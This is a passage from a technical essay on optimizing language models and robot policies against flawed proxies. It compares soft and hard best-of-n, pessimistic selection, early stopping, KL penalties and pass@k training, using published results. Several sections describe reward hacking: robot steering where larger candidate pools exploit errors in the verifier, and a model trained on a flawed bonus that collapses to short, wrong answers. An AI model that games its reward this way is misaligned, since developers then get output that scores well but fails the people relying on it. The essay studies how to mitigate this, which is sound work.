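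0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

This is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.93 at n = 6, about 0.05 at n = 470 and 0.99 at n = 50,000. A developer who stopped at the first peak would do well here, even though the curve falls after that peak and then rises again. A single peak is a reasonable working assumption for a real reward model, but it isn't guaranteed.

Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method, HedgeTune, starts from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, calculates how average true reward would change with the setting being tuned, and searches for the value where that change is zero. In soft best-of-n, making the selection slightly sharper within a batch of candidates changes the average true reward in proportion to the covariance between true reward and proxy rank, weighted by the current selection probabilities. While this covariance is positive,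 higher-ranked candidates are on balance better, so sharper selection helps. The best temperature is the one at which the covariance averages zero over batches.

The method therefore needs true rewards, at least for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger judge that would be too expensive to use on every answer. The experiments with gold judges showed that such a judge may itself be a flawed proxy.

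In a synthetic test, researchers generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy exact except in its top 5%, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. From about n = 50 candidates, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than hard best-of-n at the same n. At n = 50, 92% of batches contain at least one answer from that top 5%, so hard selection nearly always picks from the range where the proxy is wrong. But a developer who has true rewards for tuning the temperature could use them to lower n instead. In the researchers' tests with trained reward models, tuning either the temperature or n avoided the decline in true reward.

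Drawing n at random also softens selection. In Best-of-Poisson, n is one plus a random number from a Poisson distribution. If proxy scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the resulting policy is within a KL divergence of 0.007 of the anchored policy with the same average score. Matching the anchored policy at β = 0.1 takes about ten candidates on average, compared with the estimate of about 55,000 from the general bound for soft best-of-n. Sampling can therefore sometimes replace fairly aggressive anchored training while using very little compute.

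### Good proxies, bad proxies and robots

The theory gives a reason to match the temperature to the quality of the proxy. Aminian and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much true reward soft and hard selection lose. Softening adds λ log(1/p) to the bound, where λ is the temperature and p is the reference policy's probability of giving a best answer. The loss from KL anchoring has the same form. Softening also makes the bound depend on a weighted average of the proxy's errors instead of the largest error. Hard selection has the lower bound when the proxy is exact, but soft selection can have the lower bound when the proxy is bad enough. A lower upper bound doesn't prove that a method loses less.

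They also tested both kinds of selection on a 1-billion-parameter model's answers to prompts from a safety dataset. Another language model judged how harmless the answers were. With a weak reward model, hard selection got worse at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. But these scores all lay between roughly 0.48 and 0.52, while scores with a strong reward model ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85. The choice of reward model therefore mattered far more than the temperature.

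Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a larger comparison in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They used a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, with ten attempts at each of 60 simulated tasks. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a verifier simulated the outcome of each and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into the verifier's simulation but left the robot's actual environment unchanged.

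The temperature is a fraction of σ, which measures how much scores typically vary among the candidates at one decision. The table shows how often the robot, choosing among 75 candidates, finished a task without breaking a safety constraint, and how often it broke one.

| Error in the verifier | Hard: safe completion | Best soft setting: safe completion | Hard: violations | Best soft setting: violations |
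|---|---|---|---|---|
| simulated arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% (λ = σ/16) | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| simulated arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% (λ = σ/8) | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% (λ = σ/2) | 9.8% | 8.2% |

Without any selection, the robot completed 43.8% of attempts safely and broke a constraint in 10.3%. For the two errors in the arm's response, the best soft settings were 8 to 9 points above this unsteered model. Hard best-of-n gained 4 to 5 of those points, so softening added only about 4. With noisy object positions, softening added 1.3 points. Very soft selection, at λ = 2σ, lost most of the gain over the unsteered model for the two arm-response errors.

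These differences are uncertain. With 600 attempts per setting, the standard error of a difference is about 2.9 points if the attempts are independent, and picking the best of four temperatures for soft selection biases the comparison in its favor. Khattar and colleagues call soft selection a modest mitigation, which seems right.

The best temperatures in the first two cases were also quite low. At λ = σ/8, a candidate that scores σ higher than another is about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen, but one that scores σ/10 higher is only 2.2 times as likely. Selection at this temperature is close to random among near-ties and almost never picks a candidate that scores much lower.

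Hard selection with an error-free verifier completed 49.8% of attempts safely, fewer than the best soft settings did with a flawed verifier. The difference may be due to chance. But even the error-free verifier looked only five control steps ahead, so its score was a proxy for finishing the whole task, and softening might have helped with that verifier too.

Some severe failures don't show up in averages across all tasks. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda and the verifier's object positions were noisy, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. On the hardest tasks involving people, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Soft selection at λ = σ/16 reduced violations from 18% to 12%, but safe completion was still only 68%. Changing the relative weights on safety and progress raised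 safe completion to 86% on these tasks, but the same approach made results worse across the tasks where the simulated arm responded too weakly.

A stricter safety rule couldn't have prevented all of this. The researchers tried rejecting every movement the verifier predicted to be unsafe and then picking the remaining one with the most progress. With noisy object positions, unsafe choices still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75, because a larger pool contained more unsafe movements that the verifier wrongly predicted to be safe.

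### Allowing for the proxy's errors

Soft best-of-n spreads its choices according to the proxy score alone, whereas pessimistic methods allow for how wrong the score might be. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies what any selection method can achieve when it can only draw answers from a reference policy and score them with a flawed proxy.

Their results depend on coverage, which measures how well the reference policy's answers cover those of a better policy π*:

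C = Σ π*(y)² / ρ(y).

A low C means good coverage. If a reference policy passes a test 1% of the time, and π* is the same policy with its failing answers removed, then C = 100. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, there is some task on which it does worse than π* by at least ¼√(Cε²). With C = 100 and ε = 0.02, this minimum loss is 0.05. More computation can't remove it, because the proxy doesn't contain enough information.

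Best-of-n can have a larger loss than this unavoidable one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its loss has two parts, one proportional to C/n and the other to ε√n. The first part shrinks as n grows because more candidates make it more likely that at least one is good. The second part grows because best-of-n can make any answer up to n times as likely as it was under the reference, which can multiply the mean squared error by n. The best n gives a loss proportional to (Cε²)^(1/3), and Huang and colleagues construct tasks where no n does better. If Cε² falls by a factor of a million, this loss falls by a factor of only 100, while the unavoidable loss falls by a factor of 1,000.

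Their alternative reaches the lowest possible loss up to a constant factor. It uses the chi-squared penalty described earlier, and with regularization strength β the resulting policy is

π(y) = ρ(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c)/β).

The cut-off c makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm never chooses answers that score below c, and above c an answer's weight rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. The algorithm estimates c from a batch of answers. It then goes through a batch one answer at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, until it accepts one.

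In the three-option example where C's true value is −1, this policy does best at β = 0.11, where it picks B 82% of the time and C 18%, for an average of 0.64. The best anchored policy averaged 0.14, best-of-n 0.52 and the quantilizer 0.80.

In best-of-n, n controls both the amount of computation and the strength of the optimization, whereas in the pessimistic method β alone controls the strength, so extra candidates only bring the result closer to the intended policy. The developer still has to choose β, and the best value depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown.

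The pessimistic method's measured advantage over best-of-n was largest with weak reward models. Huang and colleagues used four reward models to select among 8,192 candidate answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, best-of-n with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with the model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 12.1% and 13.1%, and the pessimistic method by 12.0% and 12.4%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also used the best β for the pessimistic method but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

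The theory may explain the small differences. When every answer is either right or wrong, the filtered policy raises the probability of all correct answers by the same factor. Best-of-n then comes close to the lowest possible loss if n is well chosen. Huang and colleagues expect a larger advantage on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this.

### Correcting the score and taking the maximum

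A chi-squared penalty treats two equally rare answers with the same proxy score alike, even if that score is accurate for only one of them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate uncertainty separately for each answer. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its predictions tend to be worse on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the proxy score. They then pick the answer with the highest corrected score, so the method is hard maximization of a better proxy, based on the same principle as correcting scores for noise before choosing.

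They tested the method, which they call caution, on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with up to 512 candidates. The table shows accuracy in percent at the best number of candidates and at 512. The researchers trained the network only on answers to GSM8K problems, so the other two benchmarks test whether it works on unfamiliar questions.

| Picks the answer with | GSM8K: best n | GSM8K: n = 512 | MATH-500: best n | MATH-500: n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard: best n | BIG-Bench Hard: n = 512 |
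|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highest reward score | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| highest corrected score | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| lowest prediction error | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution beat best-of-n by 3.3 points when each method used its best number of candidates, and by 9.6 points at n = 512. The 3.3-point gap is stronger evidence for caution, because 512 candidates is plainly too many for best-of-n.

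In the last row, picking the most typical answer without the reward model beat using the reward model alone on all three benchmarks, and beat the combination on two. The reward model evidently ranked answers to these problems poorly. Some of the benefit may also come from penalizing badly formatted answers. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong answer that lacked the required final line, and the penalty moved it almost to the bottom of the ranking. The penalty may help less with a reward model that already gives such answers low scores.

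The choice of features mattered too. When the network instead learned to predict the features of a random network, the best accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded that of the reward model alone. At n = 512, the penalty still raised accuracy from 71.2% to at most 74.9% with these features, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's own features.

### When the score is the model's own probability

Language models also have to choose each token when generating text, usually without a reward model. The score is then the probability the model assigns to the text. Hard maximization would mean finding the single most probable text, which normally takes too much computation. In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne found the most probable translations from a machine translation model using an exact search over its possible outputs. For more than half of the sentences in a standard English–German test set,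 the most probable translation was an empty string. Beam search, the usual approximate method, mostly missed these empty strings and so returned actual translations.

The empty string can be a translation model's most probable output because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7, so the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008. If the model gives a probability of 0.001 to ending immediately, the empty string is more probable than that translation, even though 99.9% of the probability belongs to non-empty translations. A random sample would be empty only about once in a thousand tries. This can happen even when the model is only slightly wrong about how often translations are empty, because the remaining probability is spread over so many acceptable wordings.

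Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so it usually doesn't find the most probable text either. It would avoid the empty string in this example, but it can fall into loops in long answers, because repeating a phrase makes further repetition more likely. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that greedy decoding made its reasoning model, R1, repeat itself more and produced results that varied widely between versions of the model. DeepSeek instead sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The Qwen team at Alibaba likewise advises against greedy decoding when its Qwen3 models reason at length, warning of endless repetition and worse performance.

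These reports are practical guidance from developers rather than controlled measurements of how much sampling helps. Yu, Li and Wu's entropy experiments got good results on mathematics with greedy decoding, so whether sampling helps may depend on the model and on how long it reasons. The recommended sampling is also only partly soft, because at a temperature of 0.6, a token with four times the probability of another becomes about ten times as likely to be chosen.

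Sampling can also help a developer find the most probable final answer, which can be more useful than the most probable text. Suppose a model has 60 different correct solutions to a problem, each with a probability of 1%, and one wrong solution with a probability of 5%. The most probable solution is wrong, but a random sample is right at least 60% of the time. If the developer draws many samples and takes the most common final answer, the result is almost always right. This method still takes a hard maximum, but over final answers rather than individual solutions. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as self-consistency and reported gains over greedy decoding of up to 17.9 points on GSM8K.

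## When does stopping training early beat training to the end?

Best-of-n and sampling soften the choices of a finished model, whereas early stopping acts during training. We can see exactly what the last steps of training add in least squares regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to data by minimizing the average squared error.

### Strong directions first

Suppose training starts with all weights at zero and takes gradient steps of size η. The weights can move in many directions, and the error curves more steeply in some than in others. In a direction with curvature λ, each step closes a share ηλ of the remaining gap to the full fit, the weights that minimize the training error. After t steps, training has learned the fraction

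f = 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t.

With η = 0.1 and t = 50, this is 99.5% for a direction with λ = 1 and 4.9% for one with λ = 0.01.

The slow directions are also the noisy ones. With n examples and label noise of variance σ², the full fit's error in a direction has variance σ²/(nλ), so a hundredth of the curvature means a hundred times the noise. If the true weight in that direction is w, the expected squared error after learning a fraction f is

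(1 − f)² w² + f² σ²/(nλ).

The first term comes from signal the model has not yet learned, and the second comes from noise it has already fit. The table applies the formula to the direction with λ = 0.01 and sets σ²/n = 0.01 so that the full fit has a noise variance of 1.

| True weight | Error after 50 steps | Error at the best stopping point | Error of the full fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.20 (223 steps) | 1.00 |
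| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 (693 steps) | 1.00 |
| 3 | 8.15 | 0.90 (about 2,300 steps) | 1.00 |

In every row, some stopping point beats the full fit. But when the signal is strong, the best one improves on the full fit by only 10%, and stopping at 50 steps multiplies the error by eight.

Ridge regression gets a similar result by adding a penalty of κ times the squared length of the weights. It keeps a fraction λ/(λ + κ) of the full fit in each direction. With κ = 1/(ηt), it roughly matches early stopping, much as the idealized training run that Müller and Cayci studied matched an anchor of strength 1/t. For 50 steps, this gives κ = 0.2, and ridge keeps 83% of the full fit in the strong direction and 4.8% in the weak one.

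In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018), Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani credit Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto with observing in 2007 that early stopping and ridge regression both filter directions in this way. They prove that, with infinitely small steps, the expected squared error of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge fit. If both methods are tuned and the true weights have no preferred direction, the factor is at most 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, it was 1.004. Under the same assumption about the true weights, the best ridge penalty is proportional to the ratio of noise to signal. Without noise, the best penalty is zero, so it is better to train to the end.

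### Which side of the fit?

Early stopping has no benefit on average if a developer has no reason to prefer one imperfect fit to another. *No Free Lunch for Early Stopping* (Cataltepe et al., 1999) proves that if all models with the same training error are equally likely, stopping at a fixed training error above the minimum raises the expected error on new data.

One weight is enough to see why. Let the full fit be m and the true weight w. The two weights at distance d from m have the same training error, and their average squared distance from the truth is

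½(m − d − w)² + ½(m + d − w)² = (m − w)² + d².

Picking between them at random therefore always raises the average error by d². Training that starts at zero instead always stops on the side of m nearer zero. This helps if the true weight is also on that side and training does not stop too far short of it. Noise makes this likely, since it lengthens the fitted weights on average. According to the 1998 technical report of the same title, regularization methods amount to early stopping with a particular non-uniform prior.

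Early stopping therefore helps when full training moves the model from its starting point past the truth, and hurts when full training still falls short. The second case can occur even with noisy data. According to *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024), Kobak and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best ridge penalty on real data can be negative, which stretches the full fit instead of shrinking it.

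*On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives a formula for one such case, a model with many extra noisy features. These features absorb part of the signal and shrink the useful weights, like a hidden ridge penalty. The best explicit penalty is the total needed to offset the noise minus this hidden penalty. If the total needed is 10 and the hidden penalty is already 15, the best explicit penalty is −5. In the table above, the full fit was assumed to be right on average, but here its useful weights are too small, and stopping early would shrink them further. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) proves that negative penalties can be best in a broad class of regressions with more features than examples, and reports a similar effect in some two-layer neural networks.

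### Late improvement

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described small networks that fitted their training examples of arithmetic puzzles perfectly but failed on new ones. After far more training, the networks solved the new ones too. The researchers called this grokking. A developer who stopped when training accuracy reached 100% would have kept a model that failed on new puzzles.

A linear model can produce the same delay. Suppose there is no noise, and two directions matter equally on new data, but the training examples hardly vary in the second. The training curvature is 1 in the first direction and 0.001 in the second. Both weights start 1 away from their true values, and η is 0.1. The training error, which weights each squared distance by its training curvature, falls below 0.01 after 23 steps. The error on new data doesn't fall below 0.01 until about step 23,000. The improvement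 after step 23 comes from the second direction, which early stopping leaves out. Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai published a solvable linear model of grokking in 2024.

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Researchers first saw it as they enlarged their models. Error rises around the size at which a model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, and falls again beyond it. Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019 that the same can happen as training continues, so a developer who stops at the first rise may miss a later, lower minimum.

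### Training against attacks

Double descent helped explain why practitioners usually train for as long as they can in ordinary deep learning. Adversarial training is an important exception. It trains an image classifier on pictures that an attacking program has altered slightly to cause mistakes, and true performance is accuracy on new pictures under attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this accuracy peaks and then declines while the training error keeps falling. The table gives their error rates on attacked test images.

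| Image set | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The researchers used the test images to find the best stopping points, which makes early stopping look better than it is. When they instead chose the stopping point for a smaller network using 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images, its test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% at the point with the lowest test error, so the bias was small.

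Early stopping improved adversarial training as much as several years of new methods had. The original form of adversarial training, when stopped early, reached an error of 42.3% on CIFAR-10. This was slightly better than the 43.4% reported for TRADES, then a leading method, which also relied on an early checkpoint.

The close match between early stopping and ridge regression did not hold for these networks. Even at its best setting, a penalty on squared weights, the counterpart of ridge, left the smaller network with an error of 55.2% at the end of training. Two ways of altering the training images gave errors of 48.8% and 49.1%. Only extra images, labelled by another classifier, clearly improved on early stopping, and only when the two were combined, which gave an error of 40.2%.

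In these experiments, wider networks showed double descent, and their best checkpoints improved with size. But at every width, training to the end was worse than stopping early. Fitting the data more closely therefore helped when it came from a larger model but hurt when it came from a longer run.

Later theory suggests that the harm isn't inevitable. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that sufficiently large networks can fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data, if the classes are well separated and the data are good enough. They prove this by constructing such networks, but don't show that ordinary training would find them.

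### Language models trained too long

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge amount of text and then fine-tune it. Longer pretraining can improve the model before fine-tuning but make the fine-tuned model worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of text. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. Its score was level with that of the version trained on 1.5 trillion. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

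Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to models becoming more fragile as they train, so that a change of a given size to the weights does more damage. Their linear model learns the strongest features first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but increases the harm from later random changes to the weights by cσ, where c grows with the size of those changes. Learning features weaker than c therefore does more harm than good.

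The saved checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate, which sets the size of training steps, fell over time. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that this fall explains much of the fragility. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, trained at a constant rate for most of its run. Its sharpness, a measure of how strongly its predictions react to small changes in its weights, stayed flat until the rate began to fall and then rose steeply, as did forgetting after fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. Springer and colleagues had also trained separate small models for different lengths of time, lowering the rate to zero in each, and the models trained longer were more fragile. But longer runs also spend more steps at low rates, so neither experiment fully separates the effect of longer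 training from that of the falling rate.

Developers may be able to reduce fragility without cutting training short. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, used a method that computes each update at nearby weights where the loss is higher, which favours flat regions, as gradient regularization does. A 60-million-parameter model trained this way forgot 80% less than an ordinary model when both were fine-tuned on code to the same loss. It also forgot less than an ordinary model with the same loss before fine-tuning, so the method did more than reproduce the effect of stopping earlier. With OLMo-2-1B, using the method only for a final 50 billion tokens, after 4 trillion of ordinary training, reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31%.

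### A stopping rule for a flawed reward

When a model is trained on a learned proxy reward, a KL penalty can work much like early stopping, but neither gives a developer a way to choose the stopping point. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule for choosing it, given a limit on how wrong the proxy is.

They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Its expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by the reward for that action in that state. Each reward function therefore defines a direction, and the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree, ignoring differences that no policy can affect.

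Suppose an update moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy. The angle between the update and the true reward is at most φ + θ, so true reward must rise if φ + θ is less than 90°. This is the same as

cos φ > sin θ.

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of movement, as a share of the steepest possible gain. It starts near 100% and falls as training reaches constraints, such as probabilities that can't go below zero, and can no longer move in the steepest direction. The rule is to stop when the share drops below sin θ, which is 17% if the proxy may be off by 10°, 50% at 30° and 87% at 60°.

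If θ really is an upper limit on the error, true reward never falls before the stopping point. If the share also declines steadily, no other point on the training path has a higher worst-case true reward. A developer who sets θ too high stops too soon but avoids the fall in true reward. If θ is too low, the policy can end up as bad as one trained without a stopping rule.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Instead of a training run, they used a series of softened policies, each less random than the last. In 19.3% of their experiments, true reward rose and then fell as the policies were pushed all the way to the proxy's optimum. The rule prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops early enough to protect against the worst reward function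 within the angle θ, even though reward under most of the others would have kept rising. The researchers recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

### Measuring the right thing

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from an expensive measure of true reward, such as expert judgement. A developer with such a measure can also choose a stopping point directly by testing saved checkpoints against it. Researchers have long used held-out data this way. In *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, Prechelt (1998) compared 14 automatic stopping criteria because most researchers were choosing theirs ad hoc.

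The held-out test has to match the intended use. Judging by loss on new text, the developers of OLMo-1B would have kept training. They could have seen the decline only by fine-tuning several checkpoints and testing the results. When training on a learned reward, developers also can't decide when to stop by scoring answers to new prompts with the same reward model, for the same reason that they can't use it to choose n in best-of-n.

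A developer with enough compute can keep training past the first sign of decline and then return to the best saved checkpoint. This gives the benefit of early stopping without missing a second descent or a late jump like grokking. The held-out set doesn't have to be large. With 1,000 images and an error rate near 47%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is small enough to detect the 8-point decline on CIFAR-10 but too large to separate two nearly equal checkpoints.

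## Where does hard maximization win?

Held-out tests help a developer judge when a proxy has stopped being useful, but in some domains the developer can check every answer exactly, with little computation. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, accepts a proof only if a small core program confirms each step. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. A short program can confirm this by computing distances. The rules of chess determine the winner. For many contest problems in mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with a known one.

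In such a domain, softening the final choice only makes the results worse if passing the check is all anyone wants, failed attempts do no harm, and the system faces the same kind of task in use as in training. Suppose a model writes 100 candidate proofs and one of them passes. Soft best-of-n with a temperature of 0.2 would submit that proof 60% of the time, whereas taking the maximum always submits it. Harm matters because search produces many failures. A failed proof wastes only computing time, but a robot that breaks a glass can't undo the damage.

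The argument applies to the final choice, not the search that leads to it. In test matches, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi by self-play, always played the move its search had explored most. In training, it chose each move with probability proportional to how much its search had explored that move, and it added noise to the search to reach more positions.

### Training without a KL penalty

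Many developers now train reasoning models on verifiable rewards without constraining them to stay near the starting model. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length can move far from its starting point, so the restriction is unnecessary. Its rule-based reward is +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for any other, so the policy has no learned reward model to exploit.

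With this recipe, Qwen2.5-32B scored 50% on AIME 2024, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. But the paper attributes those 20 points to five other changes and doesn't test removing the penalty on its own. The largest gain, 8 points, came from skipping problems where the model's attempts all passed or all failed, since these provide no training signal. Another change, Clip-higher, keeps entropy up, so the recipe combines a hard objective with a softened search.

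Other developers report that they lost nothing by dropping the penalty. *MiMo* (2025), on a model from Xiaomi, and *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, report that training remained stable. *Olmo 3* calls the removal common practice, citing GLM-4.5, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says recent large open systems have converged on dropping the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) reports removing it because the policy and a reference model together didn't fit in the memory of two GPUs. Common practice is therefore weak evidence that dropping the penalty improves accuracy.

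*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps the penalty but varies its strength by domain, and reports that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. DeepSeek trained the model on rule-based rewards and a learned reward model in the same stage, so some of the training still used a flawed objective that the penalty could guard against.

### How much the penalty costs

In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics both with a KL penalty (weight 0.001) and without one, using three rewards. The first counted only correct answers, and the second added a bonus for short ones. The third added a "self-aligned" bonus for answers that the model found much more predictable after reading the question than without it. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks.

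| Reward | With KL penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| correct answers only | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| plus a bonus for short answers | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| plus the self-aligned bonus | 54.1% | 53.3% |

With benchmarks of this size, the standard error of each difference is about 0.6 points if the runs are independent, so none of the differences is clearly real. The penalty was also too weak to constrain a fully trained model. Under the earlier formula for pass/fail tasks, a penalty of β = 0.001 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^1000. The experiment could therefore show only whether the penalty affects the course of training.

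Rewarding correct answers, as verified by the exact check, had a much larger effect. When Han and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-4B on the self-aligned bonus alone, its accuracy fell from 53% to 21% and its average answer shrank from 765 tokens to 84. Training on both the bonus and the reward for correct answers raised accuracy to 71%. Their standard settings include the weak KL penalty, which evidently did little to protect the model from the flawed bonus.

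*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tests stronger penalties, with weights from 0.05 to 1, on 7B and 8B models learning mathematics. Lower weights gave higher scores. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, a common way to speed up large runs, where the model that generates answers lags several updates behind the latest version. With a long lag, training a 4B model was unstable without a penalty, and a weight of 0.005 stabilized it.

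Part of the penalty's cost may come from how programs estimate it. The KL divergence is an average of log(π/ρ), but a program that simply differentiates this logarithm at each sampled token gets a gradient that averages zero, because probabilities always add up to one. This version adds noise but no restraint. GRPO usually uses a different estimate with the same average,

ρ/π − log(ρ/π) − 1.

The gradient of this estimate at a sampled token is (1 − ρ/π) times the gradient of log π. Averaged over the policy's samples, it equals the gradient of KL(ρ‖π), which reverses the order of the policies in J's penalty. The sampled gradient can also be very noisy. If a token has a probability of 10% under the reference and 0.01% under the policy, the factor is −999. *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes a correction for this.

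In *A Comedy of Estimators*, subtracting log(π/ρ) from the reward, which gives the correct gradient, worked better than GRPO's usual penalty. At a penalty weight of 0.05, the Qwen model's scores were higher by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. An experiment that removes GRPO's usual penalty may therefore overstate how much a well-implemented penalty lowers scores.

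Some developers keep the penalty to train for longer. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5B-parameter reasoning model for more than 2,000 steps using ProRL, a method that includes a KL penalty and occasionally resets the reference model. They argued that the penalty helps a model that already reasons well, but that a raw pretrained model has to change too much for it to be useful.

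*ARMOR* (2026) questions whether the penalty is enough even then. In its experiments, training resumed from the best checkpoint of a run that had later deteriorated, with a KL penalty for moving away from that checkpoint. No penalty weight tested made training both stable and productive. The paper attributes this to KL(π‖ρ) penalizing answers that are rare under the reference but not the loss of common ones. For example, if a model has ten equally likely correct solutions and drops nine, its divergence rises by log 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.001, this adds a penalty of 0.0023, compared with a reward of 1 for passing.

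### Rewarding the best of many attempts

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, but a developer who can check answers exactly may need only one good answer. For example, one policy might always score 5, while another has a 1% chance of scoring 10 and otherwise scores 0. The first has the higher average, 5 compared with 0.1, but the best score in 500 attempts averages 9.9 for the second policy and is 5 for the first.

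In 2019, Brenden Petersen and colleagues introduced a risk-seeking policy gradient in a system that searches for formulas to fit data. The method trains the policy only on the top few percent of formulas in each batch, which improves its best results even if its average falls. The system also uses an entropy bonus to keep the search varied.

A smoother objective with the same aim is

(1/η) log Σ π(y) exp(η r(y)).

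This approaches the average reward as η goes to zero and the highest reward the policy can produce as η grows. At η = 1, it is 5 for the steady policy above and 5.4 for the risky one. It also equals the earlier β log Z, with β = 1/η and π as the reference policy, so it is the best anchored score reachable from π. Training on this objective makes the policy a better starting point for selection.

In early 2026, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues used an objective of this kind for TTT-Discover, which continues to train a language model on the one problem it is trying to solve. They wanted a single excellent solution, so a poor average didn't matter. With an open model, they lowered the upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question about how evenly one can divide a set of numbers, from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to 0.380876. An improvement this small counts only because the bound can be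 checked exactly. The search was softer than the objective, since it sampled solutions at random and sometimes returned to earlier ones that it had rarely tried to improve.

For pass/fail tasks, the corresponding objective is pass@k. If each attempt passes with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k, and its slope is k(1−p)^(k−1). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) explain in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that training for pass@k is therefore ordinary training with each problem's gradient multiplied by this slope, which is k times the chance that k − 1 attempts all fail. At k = 8, this weight is 7.5 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time.

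Average accuracy and pass@k are both highest when a model always solves every problem, but they can rank models differently when none can do that. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both average accuracy and pass@8. A model that solves each problem 30% of the time scores 30% on average accuracy but 94% on pass@8.

Randomness helped the agent without memory find the correct door, and it can also help when the goal is the best result from several attempts. If that agent is 60% sure the left door is correct and has two attempts, always trying the left door succeeds 60% of the time, but picking it with probability 0.6 on each attempt succeeds 76% of the time. This harder objective therefore favors a more random policy, even without an entropy bonus.

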